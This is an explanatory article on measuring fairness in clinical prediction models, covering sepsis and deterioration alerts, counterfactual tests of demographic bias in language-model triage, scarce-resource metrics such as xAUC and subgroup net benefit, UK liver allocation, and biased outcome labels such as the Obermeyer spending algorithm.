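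Sensitivity was also low for American Indian and Alaska Native patients, at 0.64 times that for white patients, while for Black patients it was higher, at 1.21 times. The 0.64 figure is based on only 33 hospital stays in which a patient deteriorated, and the researchers did not formally test the differences. They also warn that if hospitals move white patients to intensive care sooner than equally ill patients from another group, the index will look less accurate for the other group than it is.

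High sensitivity may not help patients much. The team reviewed the records of 50 patients who had deteriorated and found no preventable deterioration. Most of the patients were already known to be critically ill, or staff had moved them to intensive care appropriately. Before comparing sensitivity across groups, a hospital should find out how many of the events an alert could have changed.

Sepsis alerts raise the same problem. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the need for early treatment is a reason to favor high sensitivity. But in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) calculated an average AUROC of only 0.65 for Epic's sepsis model, compared with 0.79 for the Deterioration Index. In one study they reviewed, the sepsis model detected a third of cases, and 12% of its alerts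 were correct, or about seven false alarms for each true one. False alarms can lead to unnecessary antibiotics and wasted visits. Even if these figures were equal for two patient groups, the alerts would serve both groups poorly.

### Changing only the patient's sex or race

Hospitals have begun to try large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, for triage. Because these models work from a written description of the patient, researchers can write two versions of a case that differ only in the stated sex or race and check whether the model assigns them different triage levels. This comparison, which is impossible with real patients, is called a counterfactual test, and the share of pairs that receive different levels is the flip rate.

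All the metrics discussed so far compare groups of people, who may differ in how ill they are. A counterfactual test compares each patient with an otherwise identical one, and it doesn't need a record of who was truly ill. Matos and colleagues left out metrics that require counterfactual predictions, so their 63 metrics don't include this test.

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) applied the test to five models, using 9,346 pairs of cases from a Boston emergency department. Each case listed the patient's age, sex, main complaint, vital signs and medications, plus an invented first name. The second case in each pair changed the sex and the name. The researchers also ran all the cases with name, age and sex removed.

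| Model | Flip rate | Flip rate with name, age and sex removed | Flips against women for each flip against men | Net flips against women per 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 | 4.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 | 0.5 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 | −0.5 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 | −1.8 |

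(A flip against women means that the female version got the less urgent level. The last column follows from the flip rate and the ratio. The ratios for GPT-4.1-Nano and Mistral-Small-3.2 are too close to 1 to show a direction.)

Young and Matthews had decided in advance that a flip rate above 5% would indicate sensitivity to gender, and all five models exceeded that threshold. The column with the details removed casts doubt on that reading, because without name, age and sex, the two versions of a case should be the same text, so the remaining flips look like inconsistency. Nemotron-3-Super flips most often, but it seems to give unstable answers whatever the patient's sex. When the researchers gave Gemini-3-Flash the same 500 cases twice, only 0.4% of its answers changed, but they did not repeat this check with the other models.

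The direction of flips is better evidence of bias than the flip rate. DeepSeek-V3.1 had about the same flip rate with and without the patient's details. Without the details, its flips went against women and men equally often (a ratio of 1.00), but with them, its flips went against women twice as often as against men. In chest pain cases, 91 flips went against women and 10 against men.

This model would have passed a check based on group metrics. It assigned women and men to the two most urgent levels at rates only 2.4 percentage points apart, within the study's limit of 5. Among patients assigned the same level, the shares of women and men whom the hospital later admitted differed by at most 1.3 points, tied for the smallest gap among the five models.

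The two results are compatible because a few misplaced patients barely change the share of a level's patients who need admission. Suppose the model assigns 1,000 women to level 3, and 43% of them need admission. If it wrongly adds 44 borderline women, half of whom need admission, the share rises only to 43.3%. Level 3 still indicates nearly the same likelihood of needing admission for women as for men, but those 44 women wait longer than if their records had listed them as men.

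The result also depends on which details are swapped. DeepSeek-V3.1 still put women at a disadvantage when the sex changed but the name did not. Gemini-3-Flash did so only when the name changed too, so a hospital that swapped only the word "female" would have missed the disadvantage. Instructing the models to ignore demographics lowered Gemini-3-Flash's ratio from 1.34 to 1.10 but raised GPT-4.1-Nano's flip rate from 9.9% to 38.1%.

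These cases are simpler than real triage, in which a nurse also sees how the patient looks, walks and breathes. The models are smaller and older than today's best, so the method will probably stay useful longer than the rates.

### Teams of models

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, changed the patient's stated race and tested whether a team of models would correct the bias of its members. They used 120 cases from the same Boston database and built each team from five copies of one model. A team reached its decision in three steps:

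1. Each copy assessed the patient alone.
2. The copies revised their answers over two rounds, after reading some or all of the others' answers.
3. A final step combined the five answers into one decision.

The researchers tried five models and four rules about which copies could read which answers. In all 20 combinations, the team of copies gave the Black version of the patient more urgent care on average than the white version. The gap was small, between 0.02 and 0.07 of a level, which over 120 cases amounts to a net two to eight patients moved by one level. Each combination ran three times, and the Black version received more urgent care on average in 57 of the 60 runs, with no gap in the other three. However, the 20 combinations reuse the same cases, so they are not 20 separate confirmations.

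Comparing accuracy did not reveal the gap. For the 60 cases with a reliable recorded level, each model's average error was nearly the same for the Black and white versions, differing by at most 0.034 of a level. In four of the five models, it was slightly smaller for the Black version. The models tended to rate patients as less urgent than the record did, so rating the Black version as more urgent brought some answers closer to the recorded level. An auditor who checked only accuracy would conclude that the models served both groups equally well, or Black patients slightly better, even though the counterfactual test shows that white patients lose priority because of a racial label.

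Adding a fairness instruction to the final step, or removing every mention of race from its input, changed the gap by no more than about 0.02 of a level, because the five answers it combined already contained the bias. Asking every copy to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations.

Removing race from the case at the start eliminates the gap by definition, and it hardly changed accuracy. Wang and colleagues prefer to give each copy a different version of the patient, and report that this cut the gap by 67% to 94% when all the copies could read each other's answers. That figure measures disagreement within the team, not a difference in the care it assigned, because a mixed team makes only one decision per patient and there is no second decision to compare it with.

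A counterfactual test also can't show which version got the right level. Wang and colleagues argue that favoring Black patients is still harmful because it makes care depend on identity and draws limited resources toward one group. But Young and Matthews cite a matched comparison in which African American patients got lower priority and longer waits than white patients. If nurses under-triaged some of the Black patients in the Boston records, the more urgent level may sometimes be the right one. Determining that would require evidence of how ill the patients turned out to be.

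### When sex or ancestry should change the answer

The test counts every flip in triage level as a fault, which is reasonable for a broken ankle but less so for a 25-year-old with sudden pain low in the abdomen. If the patient is a woman, a doctor has to consider a pregnancy growing outside the womb, which can cause fatal bleeding. A model that gave her the same level as a man with the same readings would pass the test but might endanger her. Matos and colleagues likewise note that some sensitive attributes may reflect biological differences that legitimately affect health.

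Young and Matthews dealt with this by excluding obstetric cases and leaving 22 others unpaired, such as those involving ovarian or testicular complaints. Ordinary abdominal pain stayed in the test. There, DeepSeek-V3.1's flips went against women 2.4 times as often as against men, which the danger of a hidden pregnancy can't explain. A hospital could ask its clinicians to list in advance the complaints for which sex should affect urgency, and in which direction, then run the counterfactual test on all the others. It could repeat each version several times to measure how often the model changes its answer to the same case.

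A model that never uses race will also pass the test, because its answer stays the same when only race changes, but it can still work better for some groups than others. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* compared models with and without race and ethnicity. The model without them had an AUROC ranging from 0.72 for Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients to 0.79 for Black patients. Including them narrowed the gap between groups and left the overall AUROC unchanged, but it did so partly by lowering the AUROC for Black patients to 0.76. The smaller gap is therefore a weak reason to prefer the model that uses race.

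In triage, an error in the patient's record itself is more worrying. Suppose a device that measures blood oxygen through the skin reads too high for people with darker skin. Both versions of a test case would contain the same reading, so a model that ignored race would pass, yet it would under-triage Black patients who were short of oxygen. To detect this, a hospital has to compare under-triage rates among real patients, using a measure of how ill they were that doesn't come from the same device.

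## What is fair when there are fewer places than patients who could benefit?

Everyone at high enough risk can have a statin, so one patient's prescription takes nothing away from another. Scans, clinic places and donor organs can run out. Lung cancer screening programs in Britain and the United States use a six-year cancer risk of 1.5% as the threshold for a CT scan. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, applied that threshold to 480,488 people aged 40 to 70 in UK Biobank, a research database. About 4.8% qualified, or 23,000 people. If the scanners had room for only 3%, the service would have to rank everybody by risk and scan the top 14,400. The working threshold would then be whatever risk the last of them happened to have. (If fewer than 14,400 people had a risk of 1.5%, the spare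 places should stay empty, because a scan would do the next person more harm than good.)

When places are limited, each person's treatment depends on other people's scores. Someone with a 2% risk might get a scan in one town but miss out in another where more people smoke, although the scan would help her equally in both. If a model overestimates risk in one group, people in another group can also lose their places, even though their own scores were accurate.

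### Ranking within a group and across groups

Many fairness checks calculate the AUROC separately in each group, which can miss this problem completely. Suppose a clinic scores 40 patients and has 20 places.

| Patients | Number | Score | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, ill | 10 | 0.9 | 10 |
| Group A, healthy | 10 | 0.6 | 10 |
| Group B, ill | 10 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Group B, healthy | 10 | 0.2 | 0 |

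Within each group, every ill patient scores higher than every healthy one, so both groups have a perfect AUROC of 1.0. But ten healthy patients in group A get places, while none of the ill patients in group B do.

Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, proposed a cross-group version of the AUROC, the xAUC, to detect this:

xAUC(a, b) = P(a random ill patient in group a scores higher than a random healthy patient in group b)

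In the example, xAUC(A, B) is 1 and xAUC(B, A) is 0. Kallus and Zhou also applied the measure to a score they built from data on 4,658 people in the Framingham Heart Study to predict coronary heart disease within ten years. The AUROC was 0.768 in both sexes. But men who developed the disease ranked above women who didn't in 79.5% of comparisons, while women who developed it ranked above men who didn't in only 73.7%. If this score decided who got a limited preventive service, women who needed it would lose out to healthy men more often than men who needed it would lose out to healthy women.

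However, an xAUC gap doesn't prove that a score is wrong. In the statin example with perfectly calibrated risks of 5% and 10%, group B had three times as many people at the higher risk. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 0.57 in group A and 0.58 in group B, but xAUC(B, A) is 0.78 and xAUC(A, B) is 0.37. People in group A who will have a heart attack rank below healthy people in group B more often than above them, even though every risk estimate is correct. Kallus and Zhou acknowledge that when prevalence differs, calling such a gap unfair depends on a value judgment about who should bear the risk of misranking.

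A clinic that finds a gap should therefore check calibration in each group next. In the example with 40 patients, that check reveals the fault, because nobody in group A with a score of 0.6 is ill, while everybody in group B with a score of 0.5 is. If the scores are calibrated, closing the gap means giving some places to people at lower risk ahead of people at higher risk. Kallus and Zhou nearly closed the gap in the Framingham data by transforming one sex's scores, and the overall AUROC barely changed (0.771 before, 0.772 after). The transformation appears to have no drawback only because the AUROC does not measure calibration.

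The xAUC produces nine numbers for three groups and 25 for five, counting the comparisons within each group. In *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026) suggest using one number per group. Their group-level AUROC uses every pair of an ill and a healthy person in which at least one belongs to the group. They also made a group-level version of the concordance index, which is the chance that, of two people, the one who has an event sooner has the higher score. They tested both on the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular risk, using the health records of 166,088 Americans, of whom 2,934 had a heart attack, stroke or similar event.

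| Group | Concordance, within group | Concordance, group level | AUROC, within group | AUROC, group level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.779 | 0.841 | 0.781 | 0.710 |
| Not Hispanic or Latino | 0.789 | 0.775 | 0.777 | 0.785 |
| Asian | 0.769 | 0.840 | 0.785 | 0.710 |
| Black | 0.777 | 0.765 | 0.772 | 0.790 |
| White | 0.776 | 0.767 | 0.773 | 0.789 |
| Public insurance | 0.683 | 0.630 | 0.676 | 0.825 |

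The PREVENT equations seem to work about equally well within each racial and ethnic group. The group-level figures do differ, but the two measures contradict each other. PREVENT ranks Hispanic and Asian patients more accurately than other patients by concordance, but less accurately by AUROC. The reverse is true for people with public insurance. This may be partly because the two measures treat people with short follow-up differently.

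Another weakness is that the group-level AUROC counts a misranked pair against both groups, regardless of which one loses by it. In the example with 40 patients, it is 0.67 for both groups, although only group B goes without. Wang and colleagues treat this symmetry as a simplification that makes the number easier to interpret, but it hides which group loses, which matters most when a benefit is scarce. Kallus and Zhou define a variant that avoids this problem by comparing the ill patients in one group with the healthy patients in all groups. It also gives one number per group. In the 40-patient example, it is 1.0 for group A and 0.5 for group B. In the Framingham data, it is 0.785 for men and 0.756 for women.

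### The precision-recall curve

When a condition is rare, some researchers prefer another summary, the area under the precision-recall curve. "Precision" is their word for positive predictive value and "recall" is their word for sensitivity, and the curve plots one against the other at every threshold. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, found 424 publications claiming that this area is a better measure than the AUROC for rare outcomes. They dispute the claim, starting from a pair of formulas in which p is prevalence:

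AUROC = 1 − average of (false positive rate)

area under the precision-recall curve = 1 − (1 − p) × average of (false positive rate / share flagged)

Each average is calculated by setting the threshold at every ill patient's score in turn. The second formula shows why comparing this area between groups is misleading. If a score ranks patients at random, its false positive rate equals the share it flags, so the ratio is 1 and the area equals p. In Paulus and Kent's two groups, such a score would have an area of 0.20 in group A and 0.30 in group B, but an AUROC of 0.5 in both.

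A developer who chooses between models by maximizing the precision-recall area for the whole population will mostly correct mistakes in a high-prevalence group. Patients from such a group tend to be near the top of the ranking. Mistakes there count more because the area's calculation divides by the share of patients flagged, which is small near the top. Suppose a model ranks eight patients, and the three ill ones come second, third and seventh. Swapping the first two patients raises the area, as analysts usually estimate it, from 0.53 to 0.70, while swapping the sixth and seventh raises it only to 0.56. Either swap raises the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.67.

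McDermott and colleagues showed this with two simulated groups, in which prevalence was 5% and 1%. Over 25 rounds, they made small random changes to the ranking and kept the version that scored best on the chosen metric. Selecting by AUROC improved the ranking in both groups, while selecting by precision-recall area improved it in the high-prevalence group and worsened it in the other. On four real data sets, only one of them medical, the effect was mild, and results were mixed where prevalence was similar. The problem is therefore most serious for conditions that are several times as common in one group as in another.

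They recommend the AUROC for sharing scarce resources among groups. The AUROC for all patients together does include pairs from different groups, and in the example with 40 patients it is 0.75, not 1.0. But it gives as much weight to the order of patients at the bottom of the list, who have no chance of a place, as to the order around the cut-off. A clinic that knows how many places it has can do better by counting how many of the patients in each group who need a place would get one.

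### Net benefit that can compare groups

Unlike a count of places, ordinary net benefit measures how much good the places do, but it leaves out how badly off each group was to begin with. For example, treating nobody has a net benefit of zero in every group, even though it does more harm in a group with more disease.

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues put the missing term back. Take a group of N people, a share p of whom have the condition or will develop it. Using the same values for the four outcomes as in the statin derivation, the average value per person is:

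average value = [V(TP) × TP + V(FP) × FP + V(FN) × FN + V(TN) × TN] / N

The model misses everyone with the condition whom it doesn't flag, so FN = pN − TP. In the same way, TN = (1 − p)N − FP. Substituting these, with B for benefit and H for harm as before, gives:

average value = V(TN) − p × [V(TN) − V(FN)] + B × TP/N − H × FP/N

Ordinary net benefit drops the first two terms because they are the same for every model. But the second term isn't the same for every group. To keep it, set the value of a healthy untreated person at 1 and of an ill untreated person at 0. B then becomes the share of the illness's harm that treatment prevents, which the researchers write as λ. Since H = B × t/(1 − t) at the threshold t, the result is:

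subgroup net benefit = 1 − p + λ × [TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)]

The part in square brackets is ordinary net benefit. A group scores 1 if nobody has the condition and 0 if everybody has it and nobody gets treatment. In the statin example, ordinary net benefit made group B look three times as well off as group A. If a statin prevents 27.5% of events, as Pfohl and colleagues assumed, subgroup net benefit is about 941 per 1,000 in group A and 924 in group B. Group B is still worse off, but treatment has narrowed the gap from 20 to 17 per 1,000.

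A population's overall result is the average of its groups' results, weighted by group size. If places are unlimited, a health service can choose the best policy for each group separately, and improving one group's result does not worsen the others'.

### Diabetes prevention without a limit on places

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues first used the measure on a model that predicts who will develop type 2 diabetes within five years. They had data on 477,558 people, 94% of them white. They assumed that everyone with a risk of 15% or more would join a diet and exercise program, and that the program would prevent 58% of cases, the figure from a well-known trial.

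| Ethnic group | Develop diabetes within five years | Subgroup net benefit with no program | With a model that includes ethnicity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 6.2% | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 |
| Black | 4.3% | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 |
| Other | 3.2% | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 |
| White | 2.0% | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 |

(Subgroup net benefit is per 10,000 people.)

Every group gained, and the groups with the most diabetes gained most. The gap between the white and Asian groups narrowed by 48 per 10,000 (95% interval 32 to 66), from 421 to 373, so nearly nine-tenths of it remained. A report on the model's accuracy alone would not show this. A model without ethnicity underestimated Asian people's risk, and they benefited by 32 per 10,000 less than with the model that included ethnicity.

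The researchers also tested a program that enrolled a random 5% of people. It narrowed the widest gap by 25 per 10,000, but this was another case of leveling down, because most of those enrolled had little to gain and both groups ended up worse off.

### Lung scans with a limit on places

For lung cancer, the researchers divided the population into fifths by neighborhood deprivation. About 0.7% of people in the most deprived fifth developed lung cancer within six years, compared with 0.2% in the least deprived. When everyone above the 1.5% threshold got a scan, all five groups gained. The most deprived fifth gained most, at 5.0 per 10,000, and the gap between the most and least deprived fifths narrowed from 42 to 38 per 10,000.

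The researchers next limited scans to 3% of people, and then to 1%. They tried many pairs of thresholds, one for the most deprived fifth and one for everybody else, and kept the pairs that no other pair could beat on both total benefit and benefit to the most deprived. These pairs form a Pareto front, a set of options in which improving one result always worsens the other. Under the 3% limit, total benefit varied along the front by 0.8 per 10,000 people and benefit to the most deprived fifth by 4.2. Under the 1% limit, the figures were 0.7 and 2.8.

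Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues describe the differences in total benefit as very small and those for the most deprived as relatively large. But the total is averaged over five times as many people as the figure for the most deprived. Converting both figures to the same 10,000 people shows how much benefit would be lost by moving from one end of the front to the other.

| Change among 10,000 people | 3% limit | 1% limit |
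|---|---|---|
| Gain for the 2,000 most deprived | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| Loss for the other 8,000 | 1.64 | 1.26 |
| Net loss | 0.80 | 0.70 |

(One unit is the difference between having no lung cancer and having it untreated.)

Averaged over the whole front, everyone else loses about two units for each unit that the most deprived fifth gains, but the loss is much smaller for the first few places moved. If the scores are calibrated and both groups start with the same threshold, the last person to get a scan has the same risk in each group, so moving one place loses almost nothing. The loss grows as the thresholds move apart. A health service could therefore favor the most deprived slightly with little loss, but favoring them as much as possible requires a judgment about how much more their health should count. It could also pay for more scans, which the researchers point out would ease the trade-off.

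All these figures depend on treatment effects that the researchers assumed rather than measured. For scans, they used a 20% reduction in lung cancer deaths, taken from a review of screening policies. They suggest exploring a range of values but give results for only one in each case. If the diabetes program prevented 29% of cases instead of 58% and the threshold stayed the same, the white–Asian gap would narrow by 24 per 10,000 instead of 48.

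They also assumed that treatment works equally well in every group. If screening prevented half as many deaths in the most deprived fifth as elsewhere, perhaps because more people there were too ill for surgery, others would lose about four units for each one gained. A service that plans to use different thresholds needs evidence of how well treatment works in each group more than it needs a better risk model.

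### Who should get the next liver?

A health service can buy more scans but not more donor livers. NHS Blood and Transplant, which manages organ donation in the UK, counted 781 patients on the liver waiting list in its report on the ten years to March 2025. Before March 2018, it offered each liver first to a local transplant center, which chose a patient by blood group, size and greatest need. Since then, it has offered most livers from donors who died of brain injury to a named patient, the one predicted to gain the most survival from that liver. The formula that makes this prediction, the Transplant Benefit Score, uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor.

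The score estimates how many more days the patient would live with the transplant than without it, but only over the next five years. Modeling based on 1,808 patients assessed at the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh shows how this limit affects younger people.

| Median for each age group | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
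| Predicted survival with a transplant, within five years | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two age groups were equally ill by the UK's standard measure of liver disease, but the older patients scored nearly twice as high because the formula predicted they would die sooner without a transplant. Younger patients couldn't make up the difference by living longer with a transplant, because the formula counts only the first five years. Some older patients could score high enough to expect an offer while their disease was still too mild for the waiting list, whereas many younger patients had to become critically ill first.

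In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient charities argue that the five-year limit underestimates the benefit to younger people. They want the score to count more of the years gained, and also quality of life on the waiting list, where some patients have felt suicidal. The limit was set when longer-term data were lacking. Other research suggests that the age pattern depends heavily on the limit. Using longer follow-up, *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* estimates that a transplant adds 4.9 years of life for ages 18–29, 6.4 for 30–49, 6.3 for 50–69 and 3.7 for 70 and over. These estimates compare people who had transplants with people who didn't, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

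Metrics for prediction models can settle only part of this dispute. Checking calibration by age would show whether older patients really have so little time left without a transplant, which is uncertain because the waiting-list data may be biased. But even a perfectly calibrated five-year prediction would leave out a young patient's later decades, and choosing how far ahead to look means deciding what counts as a benefit.

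### Need, benefit and an equal chance

Three invented patients show how much depends on the principle. One liver is available, and it would suit any of them.

| Patient | Survival without a transplant | Survival with one | Gain within five years | Gain over a lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 2.5 years | 25 years | 2.5 years | 22.5 years |
| Aged 65 | 0.7 years | 12 years | 4.3 years | 11.3 years |
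| Aged 60, critically ill | 0.1 years | 1 year | 0.9 years | 0.9 years |

If the hospital allocates the liver by need, it goes to the 60-year-old, who will die first without a transplant. If the hospital allocates it by benefit, it goes to the 65-year-old when the formula measures benefit over five years and to the 30-year-old when the formula covers a longer period. If everyone should have an equal chance, the hospital draws lots.

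According to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, most countries rank patients by need, partly because it is hard to predict how long someone will live after a transplant. They usually measure need with MELD, a simple score that predicts death on the waiting list. Helping the sickest first gives priority to those with the strongest claim, but *Liver transplantation in elderly patients* warns that it can lead to futile transplants unless there is a limit on how ill a recipient may be. The 60-year-old in the table receives a liver but gains less than a year of life from it.

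Ranking by benefit avoids that waste. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes a simulation, run before the UK changed its rules, that compared several ways of allocating livers. In it, ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and saved the most years of life. The objection is that patients can lose out just because their outlook is worse or, if benefit is measured over a lifetime, because they are old. Transplant specialists have not agreed on whether benefit should count at all.

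Each principle also requires a different comparison between groups. Someone who cares most about need will compare death rates on the waiting list. By that measure, the UK scheme made things fairer, because death rates evened out across ages after it began. Someone who wants an equal chance will compare waiting times and the share of listed patients who get a transplant, and will see younger patients losing livers to older ones. Someone who cares about benefit will check whether the predicted gains are accurate in every age group, and won't expect transplant rates to match.

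It is hard to tell whether the scheme has succeeded even by its own measure. In the years before it, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports figures of 6% to 12% for the years since. The pandemic disrupted transplants during that time, so the scheme may not be responsible for the worse years.

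The UK combines the three principles. Patients who will die very soon without a transplant come first, in order of waiting time. Most others are ranked by the benefit score. But the score suits some patients badly, such as those who need a transplant for unbearable itching rather than because they are about to die. A random draw therefore sends about one liver in ten to a separate list for these patients, and 491 of 4,910 livers went there in the period that NHS Blood and Transplant reviewed. Drawing lots could also be justified when two patients' predicted gains differ by only a few days, because that difference is smaller than the likely error in the predictions and little expected survival would be lost.

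A committee has finished reviewing the liver scheme, and NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin* lists the people who will carry out its recommendations. The organization has already changed its age rules for hearts. Children used to rank behind adults for hearts from donors aged 16 or over, and they waited five times as long. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that, after pressure from doctors and families, children will get much higher priority for suitable adult hearts from December 2026.

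## What if the recorded outcome is itself skewed?

The label is the recorded outcome that developers train a model on and judge it against. Some outcomes, such as deaths on a transplant waiting list, are easy to count. Many others enter a patient's record only if a doctor orders the right test. Sometimes nobody records the outcome that matters, so developers predict a stand-in, such as spending.

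Sensitivity, the false positive rate, positive predictive value, calibration, AUROC and net benefit all compare the model's predictions with the label. If the label is less reliable for one group, a model can pass all these checks and still be wrong about that group's patients.

### Spending as a stand-in for illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines the best-known case, a commercial algorithm that helped American health systems choose patients for "high-risk care management". These programs give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. They are expensive, so places are limited. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied tools of this type to about 200 million people a year.

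The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. They obtained the algorithm's inputs, which did not include race, along with its scores and the patients' later outcomes. The hospital automatically identified patients for enrollment in the program if their risk was above the 97th percentile. If it was above the 55th, the hospital asked their own doctors to consider the program.

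It was trained to predict a patient's total medical spending in the following year, and it was well calibrated for that outcome. At the median score, spending was $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, it was $35,541 and $34,059.

But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia at the same score.

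The explanation is that Black patients' care cost $1,801 a year less than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Spending on Black patients was lower for surgery and specialists but higher for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other possible causes, including difficulty with transport, the demands of work and child care, distrust of the health system, and discrimination.

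A more accurate forecast of spending would not have helped. Suppose a health system spends $2,000 a year on each chronic condition in white patients and $1,500 in Black patients. A perfectly accurate model would forecast $6,000 for both a white patient with three conditions and a Black patient with four. Improving a model's accuracy makes its forecasts reflect that difference in spending more closely.

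### What a different label changed

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same kind of data, again without race, and changed only the label. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Black share of these patients | Their share of all costs | Their share of avoidable costs | Their share of active chronic conditions |
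|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those the model ranked highest. The model became worse at finding expensive patients, but it captured almost as much of the avoidable spending, which is the part a care program can hope to prevent. So a health system would lose little by changing the label, even if it cared mainly about money.

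A more widely quoted result comes from a simulation in which the share of Black patients above the cutoff would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers replaced white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used each patient's actual health, which a model has to predict, so 46.5% is not a forecast of what relabeling would achieve.

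Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who eventually enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within each score range would have raised the share to 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a label that combined health with cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

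The number of chronic conditions isn't a perfect label either. It gives every condition the same weight, and it misses those that no doctor has diagnosed. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, health systems choose the sickest patients on the assumption that they will benefit most from the program. A health system that knew whom the program helped most could use that as its label.

Obermeyer returned to the subject in June 2026 in KFF's podcast episode *Is AI (Still) Biased?*, which discussed how far the industry has come since the study. According to the episode's summary, the discussion emphasized that AI's usefulness and fairness depend on the context surrounding the data, however precisely AI analyzes the data. Runquist (2026) is more pessimistic about practice, arguing in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care AI* that American health systems are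 adopting AI faster than they are building the oversight needed to detect inequity.

### Diagnoses that nobody made

Spending was the wrong outcome to predict. A model trained on the right outcome can also go wrong if doctors record that outcome less reliably in one group. In this invented example, each group has 1,000 people, 100 of whom have the disease.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 100 | 100 |
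| Diagnosed | 90 | 60 |
| Diagnosed cases the model flags | 72 | 48 |
| Undiagnosed cases the model flags | 0 | 0 |
| Measured sensitivity | 72 of 90, or 80% | 48 of 60, or 80% |
| True sensitivity | 72% | 48% |

The model misses 28 cases in group A and 52 in group B, but an auditor working from the records would conclude that it meets equal opportunity exactly. Checking calibration against the same records would not reveal the problem, because scores that match them average 9% in group A and 6% in group B, although the true risk is 10% in both.

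A model is likely to miss patients whose disease was never diagnosed, because its training data label them as healthy. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) explain in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* that developers often count untested patients as negative because a model trained only on tested patients might not work for others. Many sepsis models do this, because their definition of sepsis depends on laboratory results. This can create a feedback loop in which doctors test one group less, the model learns that similar patients are at low risk, and its low scores then discourage doctors from testing them.

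A difference in testing rates alone doesn't prove that anything is wrong. If older patients are at higher risk, doctors should test more of them. Chang and colleagues therefore define under-testing by comparing patients at the same risk. Group b is under-tested if, over some range of risk r:

P(tested ∣ risk=r, G=b) < P(tested ∣ risk=r, G=a)

By this definition, a group can also be under-tested when testing rates are equal. If group B is at higher risk but doctors test 20% of each group, some patients in group B miss a test that equally ill patients in group A would get.

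Chang and colleagues worked out when under-testing makes a model rank one group's patients less accurately than another's, judged against true disease. They considered three situations:

- *The groups have the same characteristics and the same disease risk.* No gap appears, because the model can't distinguish the groups. The missing diagnoses lower its estimates for similar patients in both.
- *The groups have different characteristics, but people with the same characteristics have the same risk.* Under simplified assumptions, no gap appears if doctors under-test the lower-risk group. There is no such guarantee if they under-test the higher-risk group.
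- *People with the same characteristics have different risks.* A gap can appear, for example if a heart attack causes different symptoms in women and men.

So unequal testing doesn't always make a model less accurate for one group than for another. But even in the first situation, the model underestimates risk, and comparing its scores with the records can mislead. The model gives both groups the same scores, but doctors overlook disease in the under-tested group and record fewer cases there, so the scores look too high for that group.

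To detect under-testing, researchers have to compare patients who are equally ill. Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024), in *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias in AI*, paired Black and white emergency patients of the same age and sex who had the same main complaint and triage score. This is stricter than comparing overall testing rates, but the triage score depends on staff judgment. If nurses give Black patients too low a priority, a Black patient will be sicker than a white patient with the same score, and testing the two equally would still under-test the Black patient.

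Unequal testing can also affect patients who are already in intensive care. Doctors use lactate, a blood marker, to judge the severity of sepsis. In *Potential source of bias in AI models*, Abu Hussein, Pradhan and colleagues (2025) examined whether lactate testing varied with patients' sex, race or ethnicity, and English proficiency. A missing lactate result can distort a model's inputs as well as its label.

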